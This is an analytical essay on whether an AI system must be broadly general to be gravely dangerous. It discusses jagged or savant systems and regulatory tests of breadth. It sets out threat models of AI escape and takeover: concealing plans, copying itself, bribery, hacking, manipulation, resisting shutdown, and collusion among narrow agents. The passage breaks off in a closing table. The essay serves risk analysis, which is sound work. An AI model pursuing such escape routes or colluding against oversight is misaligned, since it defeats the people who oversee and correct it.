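Susan Schneider's "savant systems" can be both savants and general, though much of this argument assumes that a system must be one or the other. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, she applies the term to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which surpass people at some tasks and struggle with others, such as counting. She also calls them general intelligences because, unlike a chess program or Bundy's narrow savants, they work across many subjects.

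Schneider reserves "strict AGI" for a system that nobody could distinguish from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Today's chatbots could not become one just by improving, since developers would also have to "dumb down" the chatbots' abilities that exceed those of people. She warns that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

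Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that minds can be ranked on any non-arbitrary scale. Building one would require dividing all of cognition into types of task, deciding how much each type matters, and combining the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system scores 95 in mathematics and 20 in reading clocks, while a person scores 60 and 90. If both tests count equally, the person wins by 75 to 57.5. If mathematics counts three times as much, the system wins by about 76 to 68. The test scores are the same in both cases, and no fact determines which weights are correct.

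The choice of weights matters less when abilities are correlated, and not at all when one system is better at everything. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that are very good at some tasks and very bad at others, which are the ones in dispute.

Because there is no single scale of generality, one absurd mistake or one brilliant success can't settle how general a system is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which can make bad mistakes after changes too small for a person to notice. Some researchers concluded that the programs had never learned the concepts behind the labels. In 2019, however, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes researchers who infer from failures on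 scaled-up logic puzzles that a model cannot think at all.

### Jagged intelligence

Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for this mixture of strengths and gaps. He wrote that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which". The Indian Express reports that he contrasted this with people, whose abilities largely improve together from birth to adulthood.

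In a well-known example that spread online in February 2026, people asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. Opper tested 53 models and 42 said to walk, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. Yubo Li and colleagues later studied six open-source models and found that the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the goal of washing the car.

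Such examples can exaggerate the problem. Karpathy pointed out that many people judge AI by a free voice mode that runs on an outdated model, while others use the best paid systems for professional work. A failure by one product and a success by another do not show that either has a jagged profile. Even the best models still get some easy questions wrong, though. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that Google DeepMind built a test of how often models get such questions right every time, and the best model scored 92.4 percent.

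Part of the unevenness comes from reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Those skills have therefore improved faster than writing or business advice, as The Decoder notes.

Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence* offers a deeper explanation. Language models learn by passively predicting text, whereas people have bodies, seek out information and care about the consequences of what they do. She infers from the models' strange errors that any internal picture they have of the world is unlike ours. That seems right, but a system could picture the world differently from us and still be versatile.

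Her criticism of testing matters more for premise 1. Benchmarks that count only correct answers cannot detect the shortcuts she described in 2021. One program learned to classify skin lesions very accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Exams written for people are also designed for candidates who have not memorised much of the internet. Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow the control experiments that psychologists use on babies and animals. The introduction to her interview in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) mentions Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from his questioners.

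Mitchell also claims that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones in people, but not in AI systems. Establishing this requires scores from many systems on many tests. A few striking cases are not enough, because people share the failures that surprise them and ignore the rest.

### Without the word "general"

Some of the dispute is about definitions. The philosopher Daniel Story complained at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for physical skills as a bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the same article, complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", although it objects more to the question than to their answer. Chollet told The Indian Express that AI has "a lot of different skills" but lacks general intelligence, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could accept the part about skills.

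The two sides disagree mainly about how well a model handles a task unlike anything in its training data. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, a model will often perform competently when given a clear description of the task. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect performance to collapse even when the task differs only modestly from the training data. Researchers can test these predictions without agreeing on what intelligence is.

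They also disagree about whether good behaviour is enough to show intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, another commenter at Daily Nous, imagined a look-up table that held a suitable reply to every possible message. It would pass any conversational test without being intelligent, so he thinks it matters how a system produces its answers. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject requirements about how a system must work and say that a well-constructed test should suffice. For judging danger, the inner process matters mainly as a guide to future behaviour. A stolen password opens the same account however the system found it, but a system that relied on stored answers would fail when it needed one it didn't have.

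Researchers disagree less about how much current systems depend on people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models need extensive human help to formulate tasks, check results and correct errors. Chen and colleagues accept that models do not set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also makes Vinyals's point that models do not keep learning from experience.

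## The case that only a versatile system could escape human control

Premise 3, the claim that grave danger requires competence across many areas, is most plausible for loss of control, where a system may have no human user to fill its gaps. The argument that such a system would need to be versatile goes like this:

1. A system that tried to escape human control would face a series of obstacles. It might have to hide its plans, copy itself to computers its operators don't run, pay for electricity and chips, and keep people from switching it off.
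2. These obstacles call for different abilities, including planning, persuasion, technical skill and knowledge of how the world works.
3. People would respond in many ways at once. Engineers could cut network connections, banks could freeze accounts, police could seize machines, and governments could warn one another.
4. A system that lacked any one of the necessary abilities would eventually meet a response it could not counter, however strong it was elsewhere.
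5. A savant system has deep gaps, so people could stop it through one of them.

On this view, a system's weakest relevant ability matters more than its strongest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escape has ten stages and that success at each is independent. A savant system with a 95 percent chance at nine stages and a 5 percent chance at the tenth escapes about 3 percent of the time. A more even system with an 80 percent chance at every stage is worse at nine of the ten but escapes about 11 percent of the time.

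If the savant can pay someone to do the tenth stage, and this works 80 percent of the time, its overall chance of success rises to about 50 percent. Step 4 therefore holds only for abilities that have no substitute. Step 5 also requires a gap that people can exploit to control the system. A system that miscounts the objects in a picture has a deep gap, but it is hard to see how anyone could use that gap to stop it from copying itself across the internet.

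### Intelligence across domains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that AI could wipe out humanity, made breadth part of his definition of intelligence. In essays from 2008, he described intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. Optimising means steering events towards outcomes that rank high by some standard, and he measured this by how rare such outcomes are. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one a system reaches, the system has exerted ten bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is two to the tenth power. "Efficient" means that the system does this without using too much time, computing power or other resources, and "across domains" means that it can do so in many kinds of situation, including new ones.

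By this standard, Deep Blue was very good at steering chess positions but could steer nothing else. A system that could optimise across domains might also try to win by influencing the opponent's nerves, the rules of the match or the electricity supply. It would be much harder to contain, because its operators could not list in advance the parts of the world it might use. But the definition does not specify how many domains a system would need to optimise across to escape.

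Bostrom sets a higher threshold, saying that the profound issues begin with machines that could replace humans in every kind of work. This threshold deserves to be taken seriously partly because AI systems depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair computers. Machines that could do all of this themselves would leave people with much less leverage. But even if the most profound problems begin there, less versatile systems are not necessarily harmless. Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, also lists several "superpowers", such as hacking and social manipulation, and considers how useful each would be to a system that had it.

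### Keeping systems narrow on purpose

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sketched how a superintelligent system with the wrong goals might escape human control. It would plan carefully while acquiring resources and skills, gain influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and then disempower humanity, perhaps with engineered bioweapons. It would need to be good at deception, because operators who discovered its goals would shut it down. It would also need to plan over long periods, which the systems of early 2025 did badly. Anthropic's Claude matched or beat good human programmers on tasks that took a few hours, but people were still better at longer ones.

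The paper also describes how a rogue system could make up for an ability it lacks. Until robots are as dexterous and common as people, such a system would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world. It could pay individuals or companies, hack critical infrastructure, or win over the head of a rigid hierarchy, whose subordinates would then serve the system's aims. It is less clear how a system could make up for an inability to plan, since it would struggle to work out which helpers it needed.

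Bengio and colleagues think that existing narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. Their examples are programs that predict protein structures, play chess or detect cancer in medical images. No experiment supports this judgement, but it is hard to dispute. A cancer detector, for example, has no representation of its operators, so it cannot plan to deceive them.

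They also propose narrowness as a safety measure. Developers would build a broad system with no goals of its own, use it to generate practice data in one field, and train a second system on that data alone. If the field excludes skills such as persuasion and hacking, the second system could be superhuman at its job and still be unable to escape by itself. Developers could also restrict the actions it can take. For example, a driving system would control only a car, and a drug discovery system would control only its laboratory equipment.

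The plan requires developers to know which fields are safe. This may be fairly easy for a narrow scientific tool, but it becomes harder as the field widens. The same paper warns that nobody can foresee how a superintelligent system would get free, just as nobody can predict the moves a superhuman chess program will use to win. The plan also gives up some benefits of broad training. Bengio and colleagues explain that the leading systems are generalists because learning about many subjects lets a system reason by analogy between them.

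They admit two exceptions to the safety of narrow systems, both of which arise if the systems are agents that try to preserve themselves. The first is collusion between systems with different skills. If a system skilled at hacking and another skilled at persuasion could each achieve more by cooperating against human interests, they would have a reason to do so, even if nobody had programmed them to. Bundy's zoo of specialised machines might then have, as a group, the versatility that each machine lacked. The second is a narrow system that creates a more capable version of itself, which it might be able to do if it were skilled at AI research.

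Collusion is a smaller worry for very narrow systems than for moderately narrow ones. To collude, a system has to recognise a potential partner, communicate with it and see what the two could gain. A protein predictor can do none of this, but a coding system that reads messages and can call on other programs might do all of it. Showing that each system is safe on its own therefore doesn't show that thousands of them are safe when a company runs them together.

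Bengio and colleagues do not treat breadth as dangerous in itself either. They argue that loss of control requires intelligence, the drive to pursue goals, and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has almost no affordances. The system they most want to build, Scientist AI, would have knowledge of many subjects and estimate how likely different answers to a question are, without pursuing any particular outcome. They concede that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

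Their view of how danger grows is also less reassuring than premise 3 suggests. They note that because AI abilities are so uneven, there may never be a definite moment when human-level AI arrives. They expect the risk to rise steadily as particular abilities, such as persuasion and hacking, improve.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) bases a proposal for regulation on a different set of three properties. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He treats the letters of AGI as standing for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). People combine all three to a high degree, and he argues that the most acute risks would come from machines that also did.

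Aguirre therefore wants developers to build "Tool AI", which would be weak in at least one of intelligence, generality and autonomy, or come with guarantees that people can control it. AlphaFold, for instance, is intelligent but not general, and a very capable system that only answers questions lacks autonomy. Such tools can still do harm, and he compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

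Under the proposal, developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm a system caused even if nobody could show that they had been careless. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a "safe harbor" and face only the ordinary fault-based rules. A developer would need no permission to train a system strong in one property, but would have to register one strong in two and get a regulator's approval in advance for one strong in all three. A separate limit on computing power would apply regardless of these properties.

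Aguirre acknowledges that the properties are hard to separate because greatly increasing one tends to raise the others. For example, it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He tries to address this in his definition of a passive system, which must stay passive "even under modest modification". A chatbot that becomes an agent once someone puts it in a harness would fail that test. Developers now sell many models with harnesses already attached, so low autonomy is a less natural stopping point than it was for GPT-4, which Aguirre cites as a system without much autonomy.

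A savant system is hard to classify under this scheme. Aguirre counts a narrow system as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at its best tasks, but a general system has to match them across a broad range of tasks. A model that can converse about anything but reaches expert level only in programming and mathematics is too broad to qualify for the safe harbor for narrow systems. Its developer might also argue that its abilities are too uneven for it to count as highly intelligent. If a regulator accepted that argument, the model would be placed in a lower risk tier even though it would be just as capable of hacking.

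Aguirre would also let developers combine tools into systems that are general and capable as a whole, provided that people can monitor how the parts work together. Bengio and colleagues see a possibility of collusion in this arrangement. The safety of such a system would depend on the monitoring, since the narrowness of the parts would no longer limit what the whole could do.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

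The argument so far has assumed that a system broad enough to escape might also have goals that make escape worthwhile. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for this assumption fails. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk, the risk of human extinction, from two claims. The "singularity claim" is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine's only goal might therefore be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it might kill everyone in the process.

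The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept both claims but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because each claim uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to any given goal.

Müller and Cannon use game-playing programs to show why instrumental intelligence might not be enough for an escape. They ask why AlphaGo is not a threat, given that it already plays at a superhuman level. A chess program has no information about the world beyond its digital board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it could play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and might even conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to reach its goal. Müller and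 Cannon reply that such a computer would have to step outside the "frame" of chess. People do this all the time, for example when an adult lets a child win because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it.

They then ask why a system that can step outside its frame would not question its goal. If it can realise that it will lose at Go when someone turns it off, why can't it also realise that some things matter more than winning? They find no kind of intelligence that is both general enough to threaten humanity and instrumental enough to rule out ethical reflection.

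The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is all the argument needs, because a system can do every kind of reasoning in the service of a goal. A superintelligent paperclip maker could reflect on whether to preserve ecosystems instead. But it would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and at that point its standard would still be the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would usually refuse. It might switch in response to a threat or a bribe, for instance if a more powerful AI promised to maintain an enormous heap of paperclips in return.

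Häggström also distinguishes between being able to consider a thought and being able to accept it as true. A very intelligent system can consider the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence keeps it from believing this. Similarly, it can consider whether killing everyone would be bad and conclude that it would not be, because it judges outcomes by the number of Go games won.

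Häggström concedes that his reply could fail. A superintelligent system would stop pursuing its goal of making paperclips if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and if knowing them compels that being to act on them. All three assumptions are contested, and Häggström is sceptical of them. He concludes that the possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero.

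Häggström has the stronger argument about goals. A con artist can understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it, so understanding ethics does not guarantee ethical behaviour. But Häggström does not explain how a Go program would come to think about bribing its opponent or robbing a bank. He assumes versatility by starting with a system that already has every human cognitive ability.

Neither side thinks that a program confined to one game could threaten humanity. The danger from a savant system depends on whether its gaps keep it inside a frame. If a system excels at chess but cannot connect the game to the power supply, that gap contains it. A system that understands people, computers and money but is very bad at moral reasoning would be more dangerous because of its gap, at least if Müller and Cannon are right that moral reflection might restrain it. Even they accept that highly capable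 instrumental AI could cause very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Breadth as a legal test

Lawmakers have also used breadth as a marker of risk. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of these models have special duties, such as documenting how they trained them. The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

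"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rule of thumb. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude models that pass the computing threshold but do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather.

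This test only partly reflects the argument about escape. The Act singles out general-purpose models partly because other companies build many different products on them, so a flaw in one model can spread widely. The Act also covers some narrow systems, because it regulates AI by use as well, with strict rules for areas such as medical devices and hiring. But its systemic-risk category includes only general-purpose models. A model that only designed proteins would probably fall outside that category, however dangerous its designs.

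The European guidelines can exclude a model because it is narrow, but an American rule from the same period was stricter for one kind of narrow model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

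The lower threshold makes sense as a precaution against misuse, because a biological model that could never plan an escape might still help someone design a pathogen. Aguirre makes the same exception to his own scheme, in that he would put an expert virology system in a higher risk tier even if it were narrow and passive.

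## The case that a narrow system is dangerous enough

A narrow but expert virology system poses a problem for premise 3, the claim that grave danger requires breadth. Critics of the premise make four arguments. A single skill may be enough to create grave danger. People may supply whatever a system lacks. A group of narrow systems may have the breadth that each one lacks. And a system that understands very little may do enormous damage if people give it authority. Each argument fits some kinds of harm much better than others.

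### One decisive skill

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers". A system has one of them if it is far enough ahead of people at the task in question:

- intelligence amplification, or making AI systems (itself included) more intelligent
- strategising, or planning for distant goals against intelligent opposition
- social manipulation, which could win it human helpers or persuade its guards to let it out
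- hacking, which could bring it computing power, money or control of infrastructure
- technology research, which could produce weapons or surveillance systems
- economic productivity, which could earn the money to buy whatever else it needed

Bostrom thought that a system with one superpower could use it to gain the rest, so it could become powerful before it became versatile. A system that excelled at intelligence amplification could improve itself until it had the other five. A brilliant strategist with no talent for programming could get there indirectly, for instance by arranging for human researchers to choose to work on making it more intelligent. More crudely, a system that excelled at hacking or economic productivity could steal or earn money and use it to buy hardware and expertise.

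But Bostrom did not know whether a system could have one superpower for long without gaining the others, and he thought that building a machine with even one was probably as hard as building human-level AI. That makes sense for most of the list. Economic productivity covers nearly all paid mental work, and persuading a government takes some grasp of politics, law and psychology. His most plausible exception was an engineering system that could design molecular machines, including weapons, from a user's rough description, but even that system relied on the user to decide what to build. Hacking now looks like another exception, since current models have become expert at it while still failing at some everyday tasks.

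Carlsmith (2021) set a lower bar in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He counted a system as having "advanced capabilities" if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that give significant power to whoever does them very well. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system doesn't have to be an AGI, and it may be made up of many smaller systems. He admitted that some systems above this bar might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and he doubted that any threshold could include every dangerous system and exclude every harmless one.

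Carlsmith's argument about loss of control adds two more conditions. The system must make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It must also have "strategic awareness", which means that its model can predict, about as well as a person could, the effects of actions such as gaining more computing power or trying to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo makes plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

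These conditions keep part of premise 3, because Carlsmith still requires a system to know about many areas. It has to understand something about computers, people and institutions before it can see what power over them would bring, so a hacking tool that knew only code would not qualify. But the system doesn't need to be competent across many areas. It could meet all the conditions while being superhuman at hacking and poor at science and persuasion.

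He also agrees that specialisation lowers the risk. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. Yet he thinks that even specialised systems can be very dangerous if they plan and have strategic awareness. One skilled at hacking could copy itself widely, one skilled at science could design a new virus, and one skilled at manipulation could swing an election. He gives each possibility only a line. Only the hacking system could do its damage entirely by itself, because somebody would have to make the virus and somebody would have to stand in the election.

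The AI researcher Kaj Sotala took a similar approach in a 2018 book chapter. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* describes "crucial capabilities", abilities that could lead to a catastrophe and that might appear at any point between narrow AI and full superintelligence. Whether an ability is crucial depends partly on the defences it meets. The same hacking skill might shut down a badly protected power grid but do nothing to a well protected one, so a system can become more or less dangerous without changing.

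Some of these abilities are probably easier to acquire than others. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on how people become experts and finds that practice doesn't help much without good feedback. It cites a 1992 comparison of professions in which chess masters, test pilots and accountants performed well, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers did not. If machines learn in a similar way, hacking should be relatively easy for a narrow system to learn, because an attempted break-in either works or fails within minutes. A contest with the world's governments would be harder to learn, because it offers few chances to practice and the results are slow and ambiguous. Systems may therefore learn to do serious damage well before they learn to win a lasting struggle with humanity.

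A single skill could still be decisive on paper, even if every weakness counts against a system. Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, illustrated this with a small model. He scored social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 each and took a system's power to be the product of the three scores, so that a very low score anywhere drags down the total. He then supposed that three designs take equal effort to build:

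| Design (social, spatial, scientific) | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

Armstrong concluded that the most dangerous kind of AI might have a bare minimum of general intelligence but an overwhelming advantage in one field.

The model's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about equal effort, and Armstrong claimed only that this assumption might be true. The model also gives a system no power if it scores zero on anything, so it does not support the idea that a pure savant could take over. A commenter on the post also argued in favour of breadth, because a narrow system "gets to try one thing, and that has to work", whereas a general one can search for another approach. A single skill is decisive only if its first use does irreversible harm or if people cannot block it afterwards.

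### A person with a savant tool

A tool that scores zero outside its own field has no power in Armstrong's model until somebody uses it. Another participant in the discussion observed that such a tool, combined with a human, becomes the kind of lopsided intelligence Armstrong had described. Suppose a person scores 10 on each of three abilities, and a tool scores 100 on science and zero on the rest. The person alone has a power of 1,000. If the pair can use the better score in each field, their scores are 10, 10 and 100, for a power of 10,000.

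The person supplies a goal, a plan, money, the ability to act physically and enough common sense to tell which of the tool's results are useful, while the tool supplies the one ability the person lacks. This refutes premise 3 for much misuse, because the harm requires breadth only from the person and the AI system together. The system itself can be narrow and still be dangerous, as a poison is.

But much depends on what the person still has to do. Researchers have shown that a drug-discovery program can propose toxic molecules, but someone must then obtain the ingredients and make the poison safely. If the person in the example scores 1 instead of 10 on one of the remaining abilities, the pair's power falls back to 1,000. Ordinary competence may be enough for a fraudster whose tool writes perfect letters in forty languages, but probably not for someone who wants to grow and spread a pathogen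 and has never worked in a laboratory. A savant tool is most useful to people who already have nearly all the necessary skills. A broader system could fill several gaps for the same person, so breadth can make misuse worse even when misuse does not require it.

Developers can also try to control who uses a tool. A participant in the same discussion accepted that such a tool is dangerous only in the wrong hands, but expected it to reach them eventually. That fear is reasonable for software, which people can copy easily, but weaker for a service that a company runs on its own computers and can switch off. In both cases the dispute is about access, and the tool's narrowness offers no protection once a malicious user has it.

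Loss of control is different because no willing partner supplies the abilities the system lacks. The system could hire or deceive people, as Bengio and colleagues imagined, but that takes planning and some social skill, which a savant might not have.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates the two situations by who sets the objectives and coordinates the work. If a person does both, the AI is a tool. If AI systems do both and give people only narrow jobs, such as tasks that need hands, the group is still an AGI in a weaker sense.

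In an intermediate case, a reckless user might deliberately tell a system to copy itself and resist shutdown, then lose control of it. Because the user supplied the goal and the first few steps, the system would need less breadth than one that came up with the plan itself. It would still have to cope alone with whatever people did to stop it.

### Many specialists working together

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described how AI could become general without anybody building a general agent. He called the result "comprehensive AI services". Developers would build services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, and services that help develop new ones. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Once the development services worked well enough, people who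 faced a new task could have a service made for it. The whole collection could then do nearly anything, even though each service performed only its own task.

In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander (2019) explained the idea with an analogy to the human body. The same body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines, each much better than the body at its one job. On this view, evolution had to pack every mental ability into a single mind with its own drives, but engineers don't have to, so a superhuman translation service would have no wish to take over the world.

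Drexler's proposal is partly reassuring because, if he is right, people could have all the benefits of broad AI without building any system that has goals of its own. But the collection could still be dangerous as a whole, like Bundy's zoo. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), Drexler pointed out that engineering teams and market economies get very broad abilities from specialists, and that people could likewise build a risky system out of safe components. In his 2019 report, he accepted that AI services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous general agents. According to Alexander, Drexler worried more about misuse by criminals and hostile armies than about AI systems with aims of their own.

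Alexander gave several reasons to doubt that AI would stay divided into services. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people handle them with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler answered that a system with such broad knowledge could still be a service. Alexander also suspected that agents might be easier to train than services, and that people would eventually build agents because they would work better. In 2019 he illustrated the separate-services view by writing that nobody had a reason to make one AI that both translated languages and played Go. Developers have since found reasons to combine many services in one language model.

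Armstrong's usual picture of AI risk was also a network of specialists, but he was unsure that very different kinds of intelligence could work together, and he took people's trouble with computers as a warning. In his model, a social specialist (100, 5, 5) and a spatial one (5, 100, 5) might be joined so clumsily that the result scored only 21, 21 and 5. Its power would be 2,205, less than the 2,500 that either had alone. A perfect combination would score 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000, more than twenty times that of the clumsy one.

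The discussion below his post shows why the connection is hard. Programs that all predict the same thing are easy to combine using mathematically proven methods, such as letting them vote and giving less weight to those that have often been wrong. But specialists in different subjects have no common question to vote on. One participant gave the example of Columbus planning his voyage, who had to divide his time between charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships, and testing the crew. Specialists could advise him on each task, but something would still have to weigh their advice and choose.

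Tomašev and colleagues give a modern example, a report on a company's finances that no single AI agent in the group could write. One agent divides up the job. Another searches for news and the company's filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then turns the results into a summary. For this to work, the group needs:

- a way to split the job into parts that specialists can do, which Drexler calls a specialty in its own right
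- a record of which agent can do what, so that each part reaches the right one
- a shared format for requests and results
- a way to check results, because a wrong figure from the third agent would spoil the fourth agent's analysis
- a memory of what the group has finished and what remains
- a rule for settling conflicts and deciding when to stop

Some of this already exists. Tomašev and colleagues point to shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which lets agents connect to outside tools. Checking and memory are less settled. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) argues that these are the main things missing from language models, and it treats them as problems of coordination rather than capability.

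Putting more agents on a problem doesn't automatically produce teamwork. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models coordination as an ability separate from skill at any task. In the model, a team of complementary specialists can have a combination of skills that no member has alone. But the paper also reports that OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems found it hard to make them coordinate productively, because training tended to produce agents that worked independently rather than dividing the work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that groups of agents will far outstrip their members, but it assumes each agent is already general, so it gives little support to the idea that groups of savants could do the same.

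Someone who holds premise 3 can reply that the breadth has moved into the coordinator, because an agent that divides up any job and judges the results needs to know something about every subject involved. This seems right for groups with one agent in charge. But Tomašev and colleagues think that a group might manage without a coordinator if agents could look one another up in a directory and buy the skills they lacked. Human markets work in a similar way, without any trader having to understand the whole economy.

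A market has no plan of its own, however. It could supply a criminal with everything needed for a crime, but it could not set out to escape human control unless some participant had that aim or the group came to act as if it did. Bengio and colleagues worry that specialised agents will collude, whereas Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. He concedes that researchers need to study how to keep combined services from behaving like an agent.

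Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a group of agents could become generally capable without anyone noticing at first, and that the change could come suddenly if someone introduced a better coordinator. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete together.

### Authority without competence

The 1983 missile defence plan that alarmed Bundy was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan proposed with the support of the physicist Edward Teller. As Bundy described the plan, satellites would detect a Soviet launch, and X-ray lasers would destroy the missiles on their way up. The computers would have only seconds to act, so no person could check the decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started the war the system was supposed to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already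 triggered early-warning systems, and people had stepped in each time. Scientists at Britain's Ministry of Defence told Bundy's group that they agreed.

Contrary to Premise 3, this kind of danger comes from narrowness. The machine is a threat because it can process radar signals but has no information about geese, the moon or whether Moscow has any reason to attack. A broader system might have delayed its response.

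The warheads are the real danger here, and a faulty switch could start the same war, so we learn little from the example about which AI abilities are dangerous. But nobody would put a bad missile detector in charge of missile defence. People give a machine authority because it performs brilliantly at one task, and they remove the human check because it is faster than any human, so a savant system is unusually likely to be given trust it doesn't deserve.

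Carlsmith gives the strongest reason to think that such failures will stay below the scale of a threat to humanity. AI systems that do not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they won't resist when people try to stop them. People should therefore be able to notice the problem and correct it. The "flash crash" of 2010, which Bundy also mentions, fits this argument. Fast, competing trading programs helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes, and most of the loss reversed the same afternoon. The argument does not apply to missile defence, because a system that controls such weapons already has the power to start a nuclear war, and nobody can correct a mistake that takes only seconds.

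Some harm might also be impossible to stop even with more time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should. The definition doesn't mention general intelligence. People can survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air, water and food, and such a change could cross one of those limits as a side effect, even if the system had no goal of killing anyone.

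Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence because they think a system could endanger human existence without all the abilities it implies. They name three abilities that might each be enough, but some are broader than others. Technological autonomy means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals, which is about as broad as an ability can be. Social acumen means manipulating whole nations into giving up control of their resources. Their example is the part Hitler's speeches played in bringing about the Holocaust, but Hitler had an ordinary human range of abilities, and he had a party and a state to act for him.

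Replication speed is the best candidate for a narrow ability that could make a system prepotent. A virus can kill a vastly more intelligent animal. It has one specific problem to overcome, the immune system, and the animal dies as a side effect of the virus copying itself.

One weakness of the analogy is that humanity has more than one defence. People fight viruses with vaccines, quarantines and new drugs, and they fight malicious software by fixing the flaws it exploits or disconnecting the machines it runs on. A system that copied itself by consuming physical resources would have to get materials and energy and build things with them, which takes more than one skill. A system that spread only as software would need less breadth, but it would have to keep finding new flaws faster than people could fix them. Critch and Krueger's definition shows that unstoppable harm and general intelligence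 are different ideas. It is still an open question whether a narrow system could ever meet that definition, and they judged that the AI of 2020 was too limited to threaten human existence.

The breadth that a system itself needs therefore depends on the harm:

| Kind of harm | What makes up for the system's gaps | Breadth the system itself needs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user with a goal, resources and the remaining skills | One relevant skill, though more breadth helps less skilled users |
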